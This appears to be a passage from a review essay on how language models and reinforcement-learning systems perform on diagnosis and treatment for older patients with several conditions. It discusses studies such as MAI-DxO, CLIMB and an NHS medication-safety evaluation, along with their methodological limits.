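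Survival is also an incomplete reward, because a woman who returns home and walks to the shops gets the same score as one who spends her last months on dialysis in a nursing home. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on how well survivors could think or function. The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients whose treatment doctors had apparently withdrawn, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. This was sensible for training, but it left the policy with little data on patients for whom survival was no longer the main goal.

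The sepsis policies in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in their last ten hours. Some doctors may have missed a chance to save a life, but others had probably agreed with the family to stop treatment.

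### Whether fewer drug interactions mean better care

Most medication recommenders trained on patient records learn to predict which drugs doctors prescribed for similar patients. They don't learn from outcomes, so reproducing a bad prescription is scored as correct. Many of these systems also try to avoid drug combinations that a database lists as interacting.

*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares several models trained on patient records with SEMPA, a system built on the language model GLM-5. One copy of GLM-5 proposes a drug list and another criticises it. SEMPA also revises its own instructions based on past cases, scoring its drug lists partly by how well they matched the doctors' prescriptions. On 100 hospital cases, its rate of drug interactions was 77.5% lower than that of SafeDrug, a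 trained model designed to avoid such interactions.

The same interaction rules both filtered and scored SEMPA's recommendations, so a low interaction rate was expected. Jiang and colleagues therefore also checked the recommendations against written criteria for prescribing to older people. SEMPA triggered about 60% fewer warnings than RETAIN, another trained model, and included 34% more of the drugs that guidelines call for. This is better evidence, because a program that merely left out drugs would not have included more of the recommended ones. But the check measured only agreement with the criteria and did not show whether any patient did better.

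A program can reduce drug interactions simply by recommending fewer drugs. Stopping either the 78-year-old's ibuprofen or her anticoagulant would remove the warning about their interaction, but stopping the anticoagulant could cause a stroke. When SEMPA has to drop one of two interacting drugs, it drops the one with the lower score. That score depends on how closely a database links the drug to her diagnoses and how much its molecule resembles those of standard treatments, so it doesn't account for the harm that stopping the drug could do.

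In *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ATLAS, a system they built from guidelines instead of patient records. In 201 invented cases, ATLAS got the whole decision right 92% of the time, compared with 38% for the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Llama-3.3-70B with access to reference texts made no unsafe recommendations, but never got a whole decision right.

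ATLAS leads partly because the test was based on the kind of guidelines it was built to follow. When the cases omitted important facts and the system could ask only three questions, ATLAS's success rate fell to 24%, compared with 8% for Gemini. Three clinicians reviewed 40 cases without knowing which system had produced each answer, and they preferred ATLAS by a much smaller margin. They rated its safety 4.35 out of 5 and Gemini's 4.12, and judged one ATLAS answer and two Gemini answers potentially unsafe.

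### Remedies and their limits

Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that stay close to what doctors already do. Suppose doctors choose each of two actions half the time, and a new policy chooses the first 60% of the time. Each decision then multiplies a patient's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After ten decisions, weights range from about 0.1 to 6, instead of being 0 or 1,024, so every patient contributes to the estimate. The estimate is about as precise as an unweighted one from two-thirds as many patients. But such a policy can improve only modestly on current practice, and it will repeat any mistake that nearly all doctors make.

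A less ambitious program could learn only what to avoid. It would look for states from which patients rarely recovered and warn doctors about treatments that often led to them. This requires less evidence than finding the best dose. But doctors often use some treatments as a last resort, and those would appear dangerous because the patients were already dying. A warning could keep a patient from getting the only treatment left to try.

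When a program has seen too few similar patients, it can also decline to advise and pass the case to a doctor. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) puts confidence bounds on its estimates to show how far a doctor can trust each recommendation. This helps when records are scarce but not when they are misleading. The researchers who found policies recommending vasopressors near death also tried a version that gave the drug only if enough separately trained models agreed, and the results were similar. If all the models learn from records that leave out the same reasons, they can all be wrong in the same way. A program that recognised how few patients resemble the 78-year-old would often have to decline to advise on her treatment.

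## Language models and the diagnosis of several conditions at once

A language model can suggest diagnoses from general medical knowledge, so it doesn't need records of past patients who resemble the 78-year-old. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on cases with one correct answer, and the best systems now beat doctors on them. Much less research covers patients with two or more illnesses at once, and the models did poorly on the most detailed test, from September 2026.

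### Journal cases and emergency patients

The April 2026 study that Parsons cited began as a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), and *Science* published the final paper. The study tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. In one part, the model read 143 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic challenges for doctors. It listed the possible diagnoses for each case, and two doctors judged the lists. The "78% accuracy" that Parsons mentioned is the share of cases (78.3%) in which the correct diagnosis was on the list, though not necessarily first.

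Another part is more relevant to the 78-year-old because it used the records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. Fortune (2026) reports that two experienced hospital doctors diagnosed the same patients, and two others scored all the answers without knowing which came from the model. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, o1-preview gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage, the first assessment on arrival, for 67.1% of patients, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors. The model's lead was largest at triage, at nine to 13 patients, when the least information was available.

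This is a strong result for a model from 2024, and newer models may well do better. But o1-preview worked only from text, so it couldn't see how ill a patient looked, and no one treated a patient on its advice. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur warns that a model might name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

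### How MAI-DxO chooses questions and tests

A written-up case gives the reader a lot of help, because the writer has already decided which facts matter. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft removed that help by turning 304 cases from the same journal into interviews. The system sees two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Another language model has the full case and reveals only what the system asks for. If the system orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was unlikely to lead to the diagnosis.

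The system they built, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
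- **Dr. Stewardship** looks for cheaper ways to get the same information.
- **Dr. Checklist** checks that the orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel then debates and chooses a question, a test or a diagnosis. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working without the panel, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, for $795.

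Across all 304 cases, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time at an average cost of $7,850, and with the panel it was right 81.9% of the time at $4,735. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so the panel's main benefit for o3 was lower cost. Weaker models became clearly more accurate with the panel. Performance held up on the 56 most recent cases, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers probably don't explain the results.

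The 21 doctors, all generalists from the United States and Britain, averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. They were at a disadvantage because they couldn't look anything up, and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. In October 2026, *Science* published a revised study in which doctors could consult reference works. These doctors got 36.1% right, against 83.2% for MAI-DxO, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases from a hospital database, the doctors scored 46.8% and MAI-DxO 80.3%. The gap is smaller than in the preprint but still large. All of these tests were simulations. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers next plan to test the system in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical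 Center in Boston.

Every journal case involved a real, usually uncommon disease, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Their scoring also counts an answer as wrong if it adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one. This is reasonable when the journal gives one answer, but it rewards a system for committing to a single explanation, which matters for patients like the 78-year-old.

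### Patients with up to four conditions

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify all of a patient's conditions. It contains 1,600 artificial patients, with equal numbers having one, two, three and four conditions. Half come from ePOCT+, the decision program for sick children, and half from DDXPlus, a set of artificial records of children and adults covering 49 diseases that involve coughs, sore throats or difficulty breathing. Kesmen also led the work on MoBayes.

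To make a patient with several conditions, the generator picks diseases that can occur together, favouring common ones and common combinations, and merges their findings into one record. It rejects the patient if the findings contradict each other or if any disease lacks a finding unique to it. Finally, it adds one or two unrelated complaints to mimic real patients.

Six models from 2026 acted as the doctor. In one version, they received the whole record at once. In the other, an interview, they received only the opening complaint and could ask a simulated patient up to 20 questions. In both versions, the models were told that the patient might have more than one disease, and in the interview they were also told not to stop after finding one. They had to choose from a list of possible diseases without knowing how many the patient had.

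No model named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews, averaged over patients with one to four conditions. The table shows the results for the DDXPlus patients by number of conditions.

| Exactly the right set, DDXPlus | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical classifier, whole record | 99.5% | 91% | 79.5% | 79% |
| Best of the six models, whole record | 76.5% | 23% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
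| GPT-5.6, whole record | 30% | 10% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6, interview | 27% | 6% | under 1% | 0% |

The classifier in the top row is a logistic regression, a simple formula that estimates the probability of each disease by adding up the weights of the findings. Its success shows that the records nearly always contained enough information to make the diagnoses, at least for a program that had learned how the generator builds patients.

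When a patient had one condition, the models usually found it but added others, naming about two diseases on average. They missed more conditions as the number rose. In interviews, the share of true conditions that the six models found fell from 70% in patients with one condition to 32% in patients with four. Only about 35% of the diseases they named were correct, however many conditions the patient had. Telling a model how many conditions to look for helped when there was only one but had mixed effects when there were more.

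### Asking the right questions and reading the answers

A model could miss a condition because it never asked about it or because it misread the evidence it had. To distinguish these causes, Kesmen and colleagues ran another 336 consultations covering seven respiratory illnesses, including bronchitis and influenza. They matched each patient who had two illnesses with a patient who had only one of the two but the same opening complaint. GPT-5.6 chose its questions from a menu of 49, and the answers came directly from the record.

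For comparison, they trained a decision tree, a program that uses the answers so far to choose the question that should reduce the uncertainty most. They then gave each set of answers both to GPT-5.6 and to a statistical classifier. For patients with two illnesses, these are the shares of cases in which each reader named exactly the right pair:

| Answers used | Read by GPT-5.6 | Read by the classifier |
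|---|---|---|
| Those GPT-5.6 asked for | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Those the tree asked for | 23.2% | 73.2% |
| The whole record | 26.2% | 78.6% |

GPT-5.6 was worse at both asking questions and reading the answers, but its reading lowered its score more. Its score rose by about ten points when it was given better questions, and by 32 when a better reader took over the answers to its own questions. Even with the whole record, it named exactly the right pair of conditions only about a quarter of the time.

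GPT-5.6 still asked poor questions. It used all 20 in nearly every consultation, while the tree needed an average of 7.5 for patients with two illnesses. Over the number of questions the tree asked these patients, each of its questions yielded about twice as much information as one of GPT-5.6's. The tree also asked different questions when a second illness changed the answers, but GPT-5.6 mostly asked the same ones whether or not the patient had a second illness.

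Kesmen and colleagues cite similar trouble with interviews in MediQ, a 2024 test of question-asking. Models that had to ask for information generally did worse than models that received it all at the start, and simply telling a model to ask questions could lower its accuracy.

### Why the second condition goes missing

Doctors also miss second diagnoses, and psychologists have described two ways this happens. Anchoring means holding on to the first explanation that comes to mind. Satisfaction of search means stopping once one answer turns up, as when a radiologist spots one fracture and overlooks another. Kesmen and colleagues report that *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) documented both in language models, and they then looked for both in CLIMB.

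A test for anchoring used 195 simulated patients, each with two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 interviewed every patient twice, and one interview opened with three findings from the first disease while the other opened with three from the second. GPT-5.6 found the disease whose findings opened the interview 65% of the time and the other disease 32% of the time. It named both in only 17% of interviews. Gemma-4, a smaller model from Google, showed the same pattern less strongly, at 58% and 41%. Each patient was the same in both interviews, so the order of the findings must have caused the difference.

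The models' questions then follow the opening complaint. In another set of interviews, conducted by four of the models, Kesmen and colleagues checked after each answer which diseases the evidence so far supported. The evidence first supported the disease behind the opening complaint after a median of four questions, and an equally severe second disease after a median of eleven. In 46% of these interviews, the model stopped before the evidence supported the second disease.

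Another experiment varied which symptoms the patient mentioned first. If the 78-year-old has both heart failure and pneumonia, she could start with swollen ankles, which suggest heart failure, or with breathlessness, which fits both. Among 97 artificial patients who had such a choice, GPT-5.6 found the second disease in 51% of interviews when the patient started with shared symptoms, compared with 37% when they didn't. It named both diseases in 32% of interviews, compared with 27%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the gain in finding the second disease came from interviews in which GPT-5.6 named it instead of the first.

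Stopping too early would be an easier problem to fix, because a program could make the model continue. GPT-5.6 usually stopped after about seven questions in the main interviews, so Kesmen and colleagues forced it to continue to 20. By then it had found an average of 1.3 correct diseases in patients with two, 1.4 in patients with three and 1.9 in patients with four. Most of the diagnoses it added after the point where it would normally have stopped were wrong.

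Kesmen and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they were tracking a single hypothesis. The initial information suggests a disease, the models ask questions closely related to it, and they consider a second disease mainly when a finding they already have points to it. This may be because the models treat diseases as competing explanations, as MoBayes does, so that evidence for heart failure counts against infection even in a patient who has both.

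This account fits the models' questions better than their answers. A system that considered only one disease should not add extra diagnoses, yet in the menu consultations GPT-5.6 named two or more illnesses for 42% of patients who had only one. The shared-symptom experiment doesn't show whether the account is right either, because a model could find more second diseases in that test whether or not it treated the two diseases as competing explanations. As Kesmen and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of behaviour doesn't reveal what happens inside the model.

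### How far to trust CLIMB

CLIMB is a preprint, and its main weakness is that all six models ran with reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, switched off or at its lowest setting. Kesmen and colleagues defend the choice by citing cost and research in which reasoning models lost as much accuracy in long conversations as other models did. But that research concerns the drop in accuracy, and a reasoning model could drop just as far from a much higher starting point. In Microsoft's tests, o3, which reasons before answering, solved 78.6% of cases, while the older GPT-4o, which doesn't, solved 49.3%. The two models differ in other ways too, but the gap is enough to doubt that CLIMB shows GPT-5.6 at its best.

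Most of the other models were small or built for speed. Four have "Flash" in their names, and the version of Gemma-4 has 26 billion parameters, which is modest for 2026. CLIMB therefore gives little evidence about the strongest systems. It also didn't test any model in a panel like MAI-DxO's, which includes a Dr. Challenger role meant partly to prevent anchoring. Nori and colleagues reviewed cases where the panel disagreed with o3 working alone, and found that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed direction where o3 stuck to its first impression.

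The artificial patients are also a problem. The generator mostly adds the findings of separate diseases together, but real diseases affect each other, as when an infection triggers heart failure. Most of the patients were also children or middle-aged adults, and many of their conditions were short infections. The 78-year-old has something new plus long-term diseases, such as arthritis, that her doctor already knows about and doesn't have to discover in an interview.

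The simulated patient may have misled the models too. Before the main test, Kesmen and colleagues asked it 30 questions about symptoms that the patients it played did not have, and it got about five wrong. At that error rate, a 20-question interview could introduce two or three false symptoms, which might explain some of the wrong diagnoses that appeared as the questions continued. These errors can't explain the failures with the whole record or with the menu, because neither of those tests used a simulated patient.

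Exact-set scoring is strict. If the 78-year-old has heart failure and pneumonia, a model that names both and adds bronchitis gets the same score as one that names neither, though the first would be far more useful to her doctor. Some combinations in the respiratory test are hard to take seriously as two diagnoses, such as acute together with chronic sinusitis. Kesmen and colleagues therefore also report the Jaccard score, which gives partial credit:

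J = diseases correctly named / all diseases that are either named or present

Naming heart failure, pneumonia and bronchitis would score 2/3. On this measure, GPT-5.6 averaged 0.46 with the whole DDXPlus record and 0.29 in interviews. These scores are still poor, but much less extreme than the single-digit percentages.

The comparison with the classifier is also somewhat unfair, because the classifier was trained on nearly 80,000 patients made by the same generator, whereas the models had no such examples. The classifier's scores of 99% to 100% on the ePOCT+ patients mean very little, since 43% of newly generated cases there were duplicates of test cases. A comparison with doctors would be more informative. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the models' failure comes from the models and how much from an artificial task that experienced doctors might also find difficult.

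The anchoring experiment is more convincing than the headline scores because it compares two interviews with the same patient, so strict scoring and odd combinations of diseases affect both about equally. The opening complaint had a large effect on what GPT-5.6 found with reasoning switched off. The most useful next step is probably to test whether this effect persists with reasoning switched on, which would be fairly inexpensive.

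### What success on single answers implies

The o1-preview and MAI-DxO results show that language models contain a great deal of knowledge about individual diseases and can apply it when information is scarce. A good model would very likely suggest heart failure, pneumonia or both within moments of being given the 78-year-old's case. That could help a tired doctor who had thought of only one of them.

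But a list of possible diagnoses doesn't establish which of them she has. A differential diagnosis that included heart failure and pneumonia would count as correct if she had either one, and her doctor would still not know whether to treat both. Tests that require a single answer can also hide the problem. In CLIMB's interviews, as the number of conditions rose, the models became more likely to name at least one true condition, because there were more to find, but less likely to name them all. A benchmark that gave credit for any correct diagnosis would have given the models higher scores on patients with more conditions.

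Even the list of possible diagnoses may be weaker than the headline results suggest. In *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 short cases and found that differential diagnosis was a weak point. This is compatible with o1-preview's success on the journal cases, because a list can contain the right answer and still be a poor differential, for instance by leaving out a dangerous alternative that the doctor needs to exclude.

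Finding a second illness also requires different questions from identifying the first. MAI-DxO chooses tests that separate the leading diagnoses. Once the 78-year-old's scan shows fluid, heart failure is much more likely than the alternatives, and a system looking for a single diagnosis has little reason to continue. The useful next step is to ask which symptoms heart failure doesn't explain, such as a fever or a cough that brings up phlegm. A panel could include a role for asking this, and some models may already do it when given time to reason.

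Until someone tests that, her doctor should not take a model's failure to mention an infection as evidence that she doesn't have one. A general instruction to look for other diseases wasn't enough in CLIMB. Asking the model directly about pneumonia and giving it the relevant findings would probably work better, but only if the doctor has already thought of pneumonia. GPT-5.6 found second diseases more often when a symptom pointed to them.

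## Language models and the choice between conflicting treatments

Even if a model correctly identifies both heart failure and an infection in the 78-year-old, someone still has to decide which treatments to give and which to withhold. On tidy written cases, the best models of 2026 resolve most conflicts between guidelines in a way an expert had approved. On real patients' records, a weaker model from 2025 nearly always detected that something was wrong, but it found every problem and the right remedy for only about a third of the patients who needed a change.

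### How a model reaches a recommendation

An LLM writes its advice one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it uses what it learned in training to calculate how likely each possible next piece is, given the patient's story and the text so far, and then picks one. It doesn't have to look up a rule or calculate an expected value, but it may write out such steps before it answers, and those steps affect the answer.

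This lets a model advise on combinations that nobody has listed. Its training data may not describe any woman with the same four conditions as the 78-year-old, but it includes many texts on ibuprofen and the kidneys, ibuprofen and bleeding, and other treatments for painful knees. The model can draw on all of these to advise stopping the ibuprofen and trying something else.

Language models generate text in a way that does not guarantee correct or consistent advice. According to the review *A roadmap for medical large language models*, training a model to predict text favours coherence over calibrated correctness, so the model can give plausible but unsupported advice when information is incomplete. If a model has a 60% chance of advising "stop the drug" and a 40% chance of advising "continue", two runs on the same patient will disagree 48% of the time. Developers can make repeated answers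 nearly identical by having the model always pick the most likely continuation, but rewording the case may still change the answer.

The order of the information can matter too. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) studied this by giving six models a correct document and one that contradicted it, then swapping their order. Unlike a solver, a model also doesn't compare every pair of recommendations, which may be why GPT-5 missed most of the conflicts between guideline rules in Xie and Du's test.

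### Medication reviews for 277 NHS patients

Most tests of medical LLMs use invented patients, but Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, used the records of 277 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, north-west England. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, to carry out a medication review, which checks whether a patient's drugs are still safe and useful. The model had to list the problems that mattered and propose a specific action. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then marked its answers.

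| Question | Patients |
|---|---|
| Did the model flag patients who had a problem? | 206 of 206 (sensitivity 100%) |
| Did it leave alone patients who had none? | 59 of 71 (specificity 83.1%) |
| When there was a problem, did it identify all the problems correctly? | 121 of 206 |
| When it did, was its proposed action fully right? | 71 of 121 |
| Was everything right? | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

The 130 patients in the last row include the 59 for whom the right answer was to do nothing. Among the 206 patients who had a problem, the model got everything right for only 71 (34%). It never got the problems completely wrong, but it missed something in 28 patients and mixed real problems with mistaken ones in 57.

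Simple rules would have caught some of the problems the model missed. The researchers had chosen some of the patients because they triggered one of eight standard prescribing warnings, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a stomach ulcer. The reviewer agreed with about 70% of these warnings. Among 52 patients whose warning the reviewer accepted, the model named the problem in 43 and missed it in nine. A clinic could use both, since the rules cost almost nothing to run once written.

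A clinician judged that most of the model's mistakes would do little or no harm if someone followed the advice without checking it: 48.3% would cause no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm. But medication reviews mostly concern long-term drugs, and the same kinds of mistake could be much more dangerous when the 78-year-old arrives in the emergency department.

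### Five kinds of failure

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Of these, 25 (14%) were errors of fact. In the other 153 (86%), the model failed to apply its knowledge to the patient or to the way care works.

Overconfidence was the largest group, with 51 failures. In one case, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation was taking verapamil, a drug that slows the heart but can make heart failure worse. The model recommended stopping it immediately. The reviewer objected that the verapamil was controlling her heart rate, so a doctor should find out why she was on it, consider safer alternatives and talk to a specialist before changing anything. This was the only failure that could have caused severe harm.

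The model's instructions may have contributed to this. The model had to be specific and decisive, and could not give answers such as "refer to specialist" unless it also stated what needed to happen. The instructions' example of a correct answer was to stop verapamil immediately in a patient who was also taking a beta blocker. A model that copies this example will sometimes give the wrong advice.

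In 49 cases the model applied a guideline without adjusting it to the patient. Another patient had atrial fibrillation, heart failure and low blood pressure, and was taking several drugs that lower blood pressure. The model correctly concluded that one of them should be stopped, and chose nebivolol, a beta blocker. But nebivolol was also controlling the patient's heart rate, and stopping it could have led to a hospital admission. Stopping amlodipine would have been safer. Choices like this are central to treating patients with several conditions, but the model didn't mention that nebivolol had two uses or express any uncertainty.

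Another 30 failures came from misunderstanding how British care works. A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The model called this a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller one, but her intended dose was 3.75 mg and no single tablet contains that amount. The instructions included a warning that doctors often combine tablets this way.

Several of the 25 factual errors involved drugs applied to the skin. An 82-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease was using ibuprofen gel for pain, and the model recommended stopping it immediately because of the danger to her kidneys. According to the reviewer, too little ibuprofen enters the blood from a gel to pose much risk. A gel might be a good compromise for the 78-year-old, who should probably give up ibuprofen tablets, but a model that made the same error would rule it out.

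In the remaining 23 cases, the model's recommendation had the right goal but an unsafe way of reaching it. In one case, it recommended that a severely obese 27-year-old woman stop her contraceptive pill, on the grounds that the pill was less effective at her weight. It recommended discussing other methods afterwards, which would have left her without contraception in the meantime.

These categories are somewhat arbitrary. For example, the model recommended a 6 mg perindopril tablet, which does not exist, and Normand and colleagues counted this as a misunderstanding of practice rather than an error of fact. But even if all 30 failures about British practice were factual errors, such errors would make up only 31% of the total. Giving a model a better drug reference would therefore help with a minority of its mistakes.

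### When to stop a drug

Deprescribing means reducing or stopping a drug whose benefit no longer justifies its harms or burden. The model sometimes deprescribed too little and sometimes too much. In one case, an 80-year-old woman with coronary heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and advanced frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, but the reviewer thought it was appropriate to stop them for someone near the end of life.

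With other patients, the model failed to flag drugs that probably no longer helped. One was an 87-year-old man with dementia who had suffered falls and was receiving palliative care, which aims at comfort. The model identified duplicate prescriptions for one heart drug and an interaction between that drug and his dementia drug, but not that he might no longer need a statin. The instructions said that missing preventive drugs did not require action in very frail patients, so at least the advice to the 80-year-old contradicted them.

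Stopping a drug also takes planning. The model correctly identified that amitriptyline was a poor choice for a 76-year-old woman with memory problems and constipation, but recommended stopping it immediately when the dose should be reduced over several weeks. These examples don't show how often a model gets deprescribing wrong, because Normand and colleagues did not score it separately. They suggest that before following any advice to stop a drug, a doctor should check why the patient takes it and how to stop it safely.

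### How reliable the NHS results are

The model did worse on patients with more complicated cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.83 for patients taking up to four drugs and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. But these three factors together explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so a doctor could not safely assume the advice was right just because the case was simple.

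Its advice also changed from run to run. The researchers ran the model ten times on each patient and had another LLM score the results on a similar scale. The best and worst scores for the same patient differed by 0.55 on average, and only 14% of patients got consistently similar scores. The scores varied much less when the second LLM scored the same answer again, so most of the variation came from the model's advice.

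The perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate. The only reviewer saw the model's answer while judging each patient, and may have accepted some problems that an independent reviewer would not have raised. When the researchers ran the model again, it flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged before, but cleared only 62.9% of those it had cleared before. They calculate that a new run would agree with the reviewer about whether there was a problem in at most 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the reviewer saw. The gap suggests that seeing the model's answer influenced the reviewer's judgments.

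A single reviewer can also be wrong. In one vignette, the model recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease, and the reviewer counted this as an error because her predicted ten-year risk was below 10%. That threshold is for people who don't yet have heart disease, so the model was probably right.

The reviewer and the model also worked from coded records without the doctors' notes. A code may show that a woman stopped her aspirin, but not that she and her doctor agreed on it after a long conversation. Some of the failures of context may therefore be due to information missing from the records. A doctor in a clinic could read the notes or ask the patient, but the model had to answer immediately using only the coded records.

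The results are weak evidence about the best current systems, because Normand and colleagues had to use models small enough to run inside the secure system that held the records. The three other models they tried, including MedGemma, which Google had trained further on medical material, all did worse than gpt-oss-120b. More reasoning did not clearly help gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.46 at its medium setting and 0.44 at its high one, a difference that could be due to chance.

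### One doctor or a team of specialists

When treatments for a patient's conditions conflict, a general practitioner may ask several specialists to agree on a plan. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulating this discussion improves an LLM's advice. One copy of the model played the general practitioner, who set goals for the patient, looked for conflicts and called in simulated specialists to discuss them for up to five rounds. The researchers compared this team with a single model that followed the same steps without the specialists, and with one that just proposed a plan. They used four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

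One of their four cases is a 76-year-old woman who has had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood to the brain that often precedes a stroke. She takes aspirin to prevent a stroke, but it has given her an ulcer. She therefore also takes a proton-pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid, but it can worsen her osteoporosis. The reference standard gave three options:

| Option | Stroke prevention | What she risks |
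|---|---|---|
| Replace aspirin with clopidogrel and stop the acid drug (preferred) | Clopidogrel | A smaller risk of another ulcer |
| Keep both drugs | Aspirin | Weaker bones |
| Keep aspirin and stop the acid drug | Aspirin | Another ulcer |

The preferred option works because replacing aspirin removes the main reason for the acid drug, and with it the threat to her bones. To find this option, a model has to identify what each drug is for, not just which one causes problems. Only Qwen2.5 did so, and it needed the intermediate steps but not the specialists. The other models only added or removed drugs.

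All the advice on this case was correct but incomplete. The scoring makes the omissions look worse than they were because it counted the actions in all three options. Qwen2.5 found the best plan but scored only two out of seven for completeness, while Mistral-Small scored five out of seven without finding it. A doctor would probably prefer Qwen2.5's answer. The preferred option was also partly out of date. Current guidelines recommend continuing the acid drug, so Wu, Chen and colleagues accepted answers that kept it.

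Across the four cases, the single model that worked in steps did about as well as the team. The team's one notable success was with a man who needed urgent lung surgery two months after receiving a stent, a tube that holds a heart artery open. The drugs that stop clots from blocking the stent would make him bleed during the operation. Mistral-Small alone suggested three of the six recommended actions, while its team suggested all or part of nearly every one, including a short-acting drug to protect the stent until surgery. With only four cases, this difference could easily be luck.

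In an earlier design, each simulated specialist wrote a separate treatment plan, and the system merged the plans. This added unnecessary drugs and created new conflicts, much as following every guideline at once did for the patient in Boyd and colleagues' study. The final version consulted specialists only about conflicts that the general practitioner had found.

### Conflicting diets

The most recent models did much better on a test of dietary advice, which can conflict in the same way as drug treatment. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues, 2026) used 76 artificial cases written in Turkish and English. The patients had one condition, two conditions with compatible diets, or two or three conditions with at least one dietary conflict. For example, wholegrain foods and legumes are good for diabetes but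 contain potassium and phosphorus, which people with kidney disease may need to limit.

In October 2026, nine models each wrote a diet plan for every case. A panel of LLMs graded the plans against checklists based on rules that a dietitian had approved. The checklists specified the acceptable way to resolve each conflict, and partial answers received no credit on this measure.

| Model | Checklist covered, English | Conflicts fully resolved, English | Conflicts fully resolved, Turkish |
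|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 80% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 67% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% | 64% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 64% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 5% | 0% |

The five proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, resolved between 57% and 89% of the conflicts. Two small models adapted for Turkish resolved none. Llama 3.3, from 2024, trailed the leading models of 2026, so the results of older systems are a poor guide to current ones. Every model still scored lower on conflicts than on the checklist as a whole, though partly because only the checklist gave credit for partial answers.

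One failure involved a 46-year-old woman with obesity and chronic kidney disease. GPT-6 Luna correctly limited her protein to protect her kidneys, but set her energy intake at about 1,500 kcal a day, while the answer key required 1,668 to 1,868. Under the study's own formula, she would need about 1,310 to 1,560 kcal if she had only obesity, so the model's figure was reasonable for weight loss but below the key's minimum for kidney disease. Two of the three judges called it a critical safety problem. A dietitian who gave more weight to her obesity might disagree, and Göz and colleagues acknowledge that other targets could be correct.

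The marking was fairly reliable. The dietitian marked 300 checklist items without knowing which model had written each plan, and she agreed with the panel on 90% of them. But she had also approved the rules behind the checklists, so her agreement shows that the panel applied her standard but doesn't show that other experts would share it. The cases were also complete and unambiguous, with no missing drugs or contradictory records.

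### Old guidance and new

A model can also give contradictory advice because its training text contains both old and new guidelines. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, measured this with DriftMedQA, also known as ConflictMedQA. They took 195 current recommendations on diabetes and HIV and wrote an incompatible, seemingly outdated version of each. They turned these into 4,290 short patient scenarios and tested whether seven models accepted the current advice and rejected the other version.

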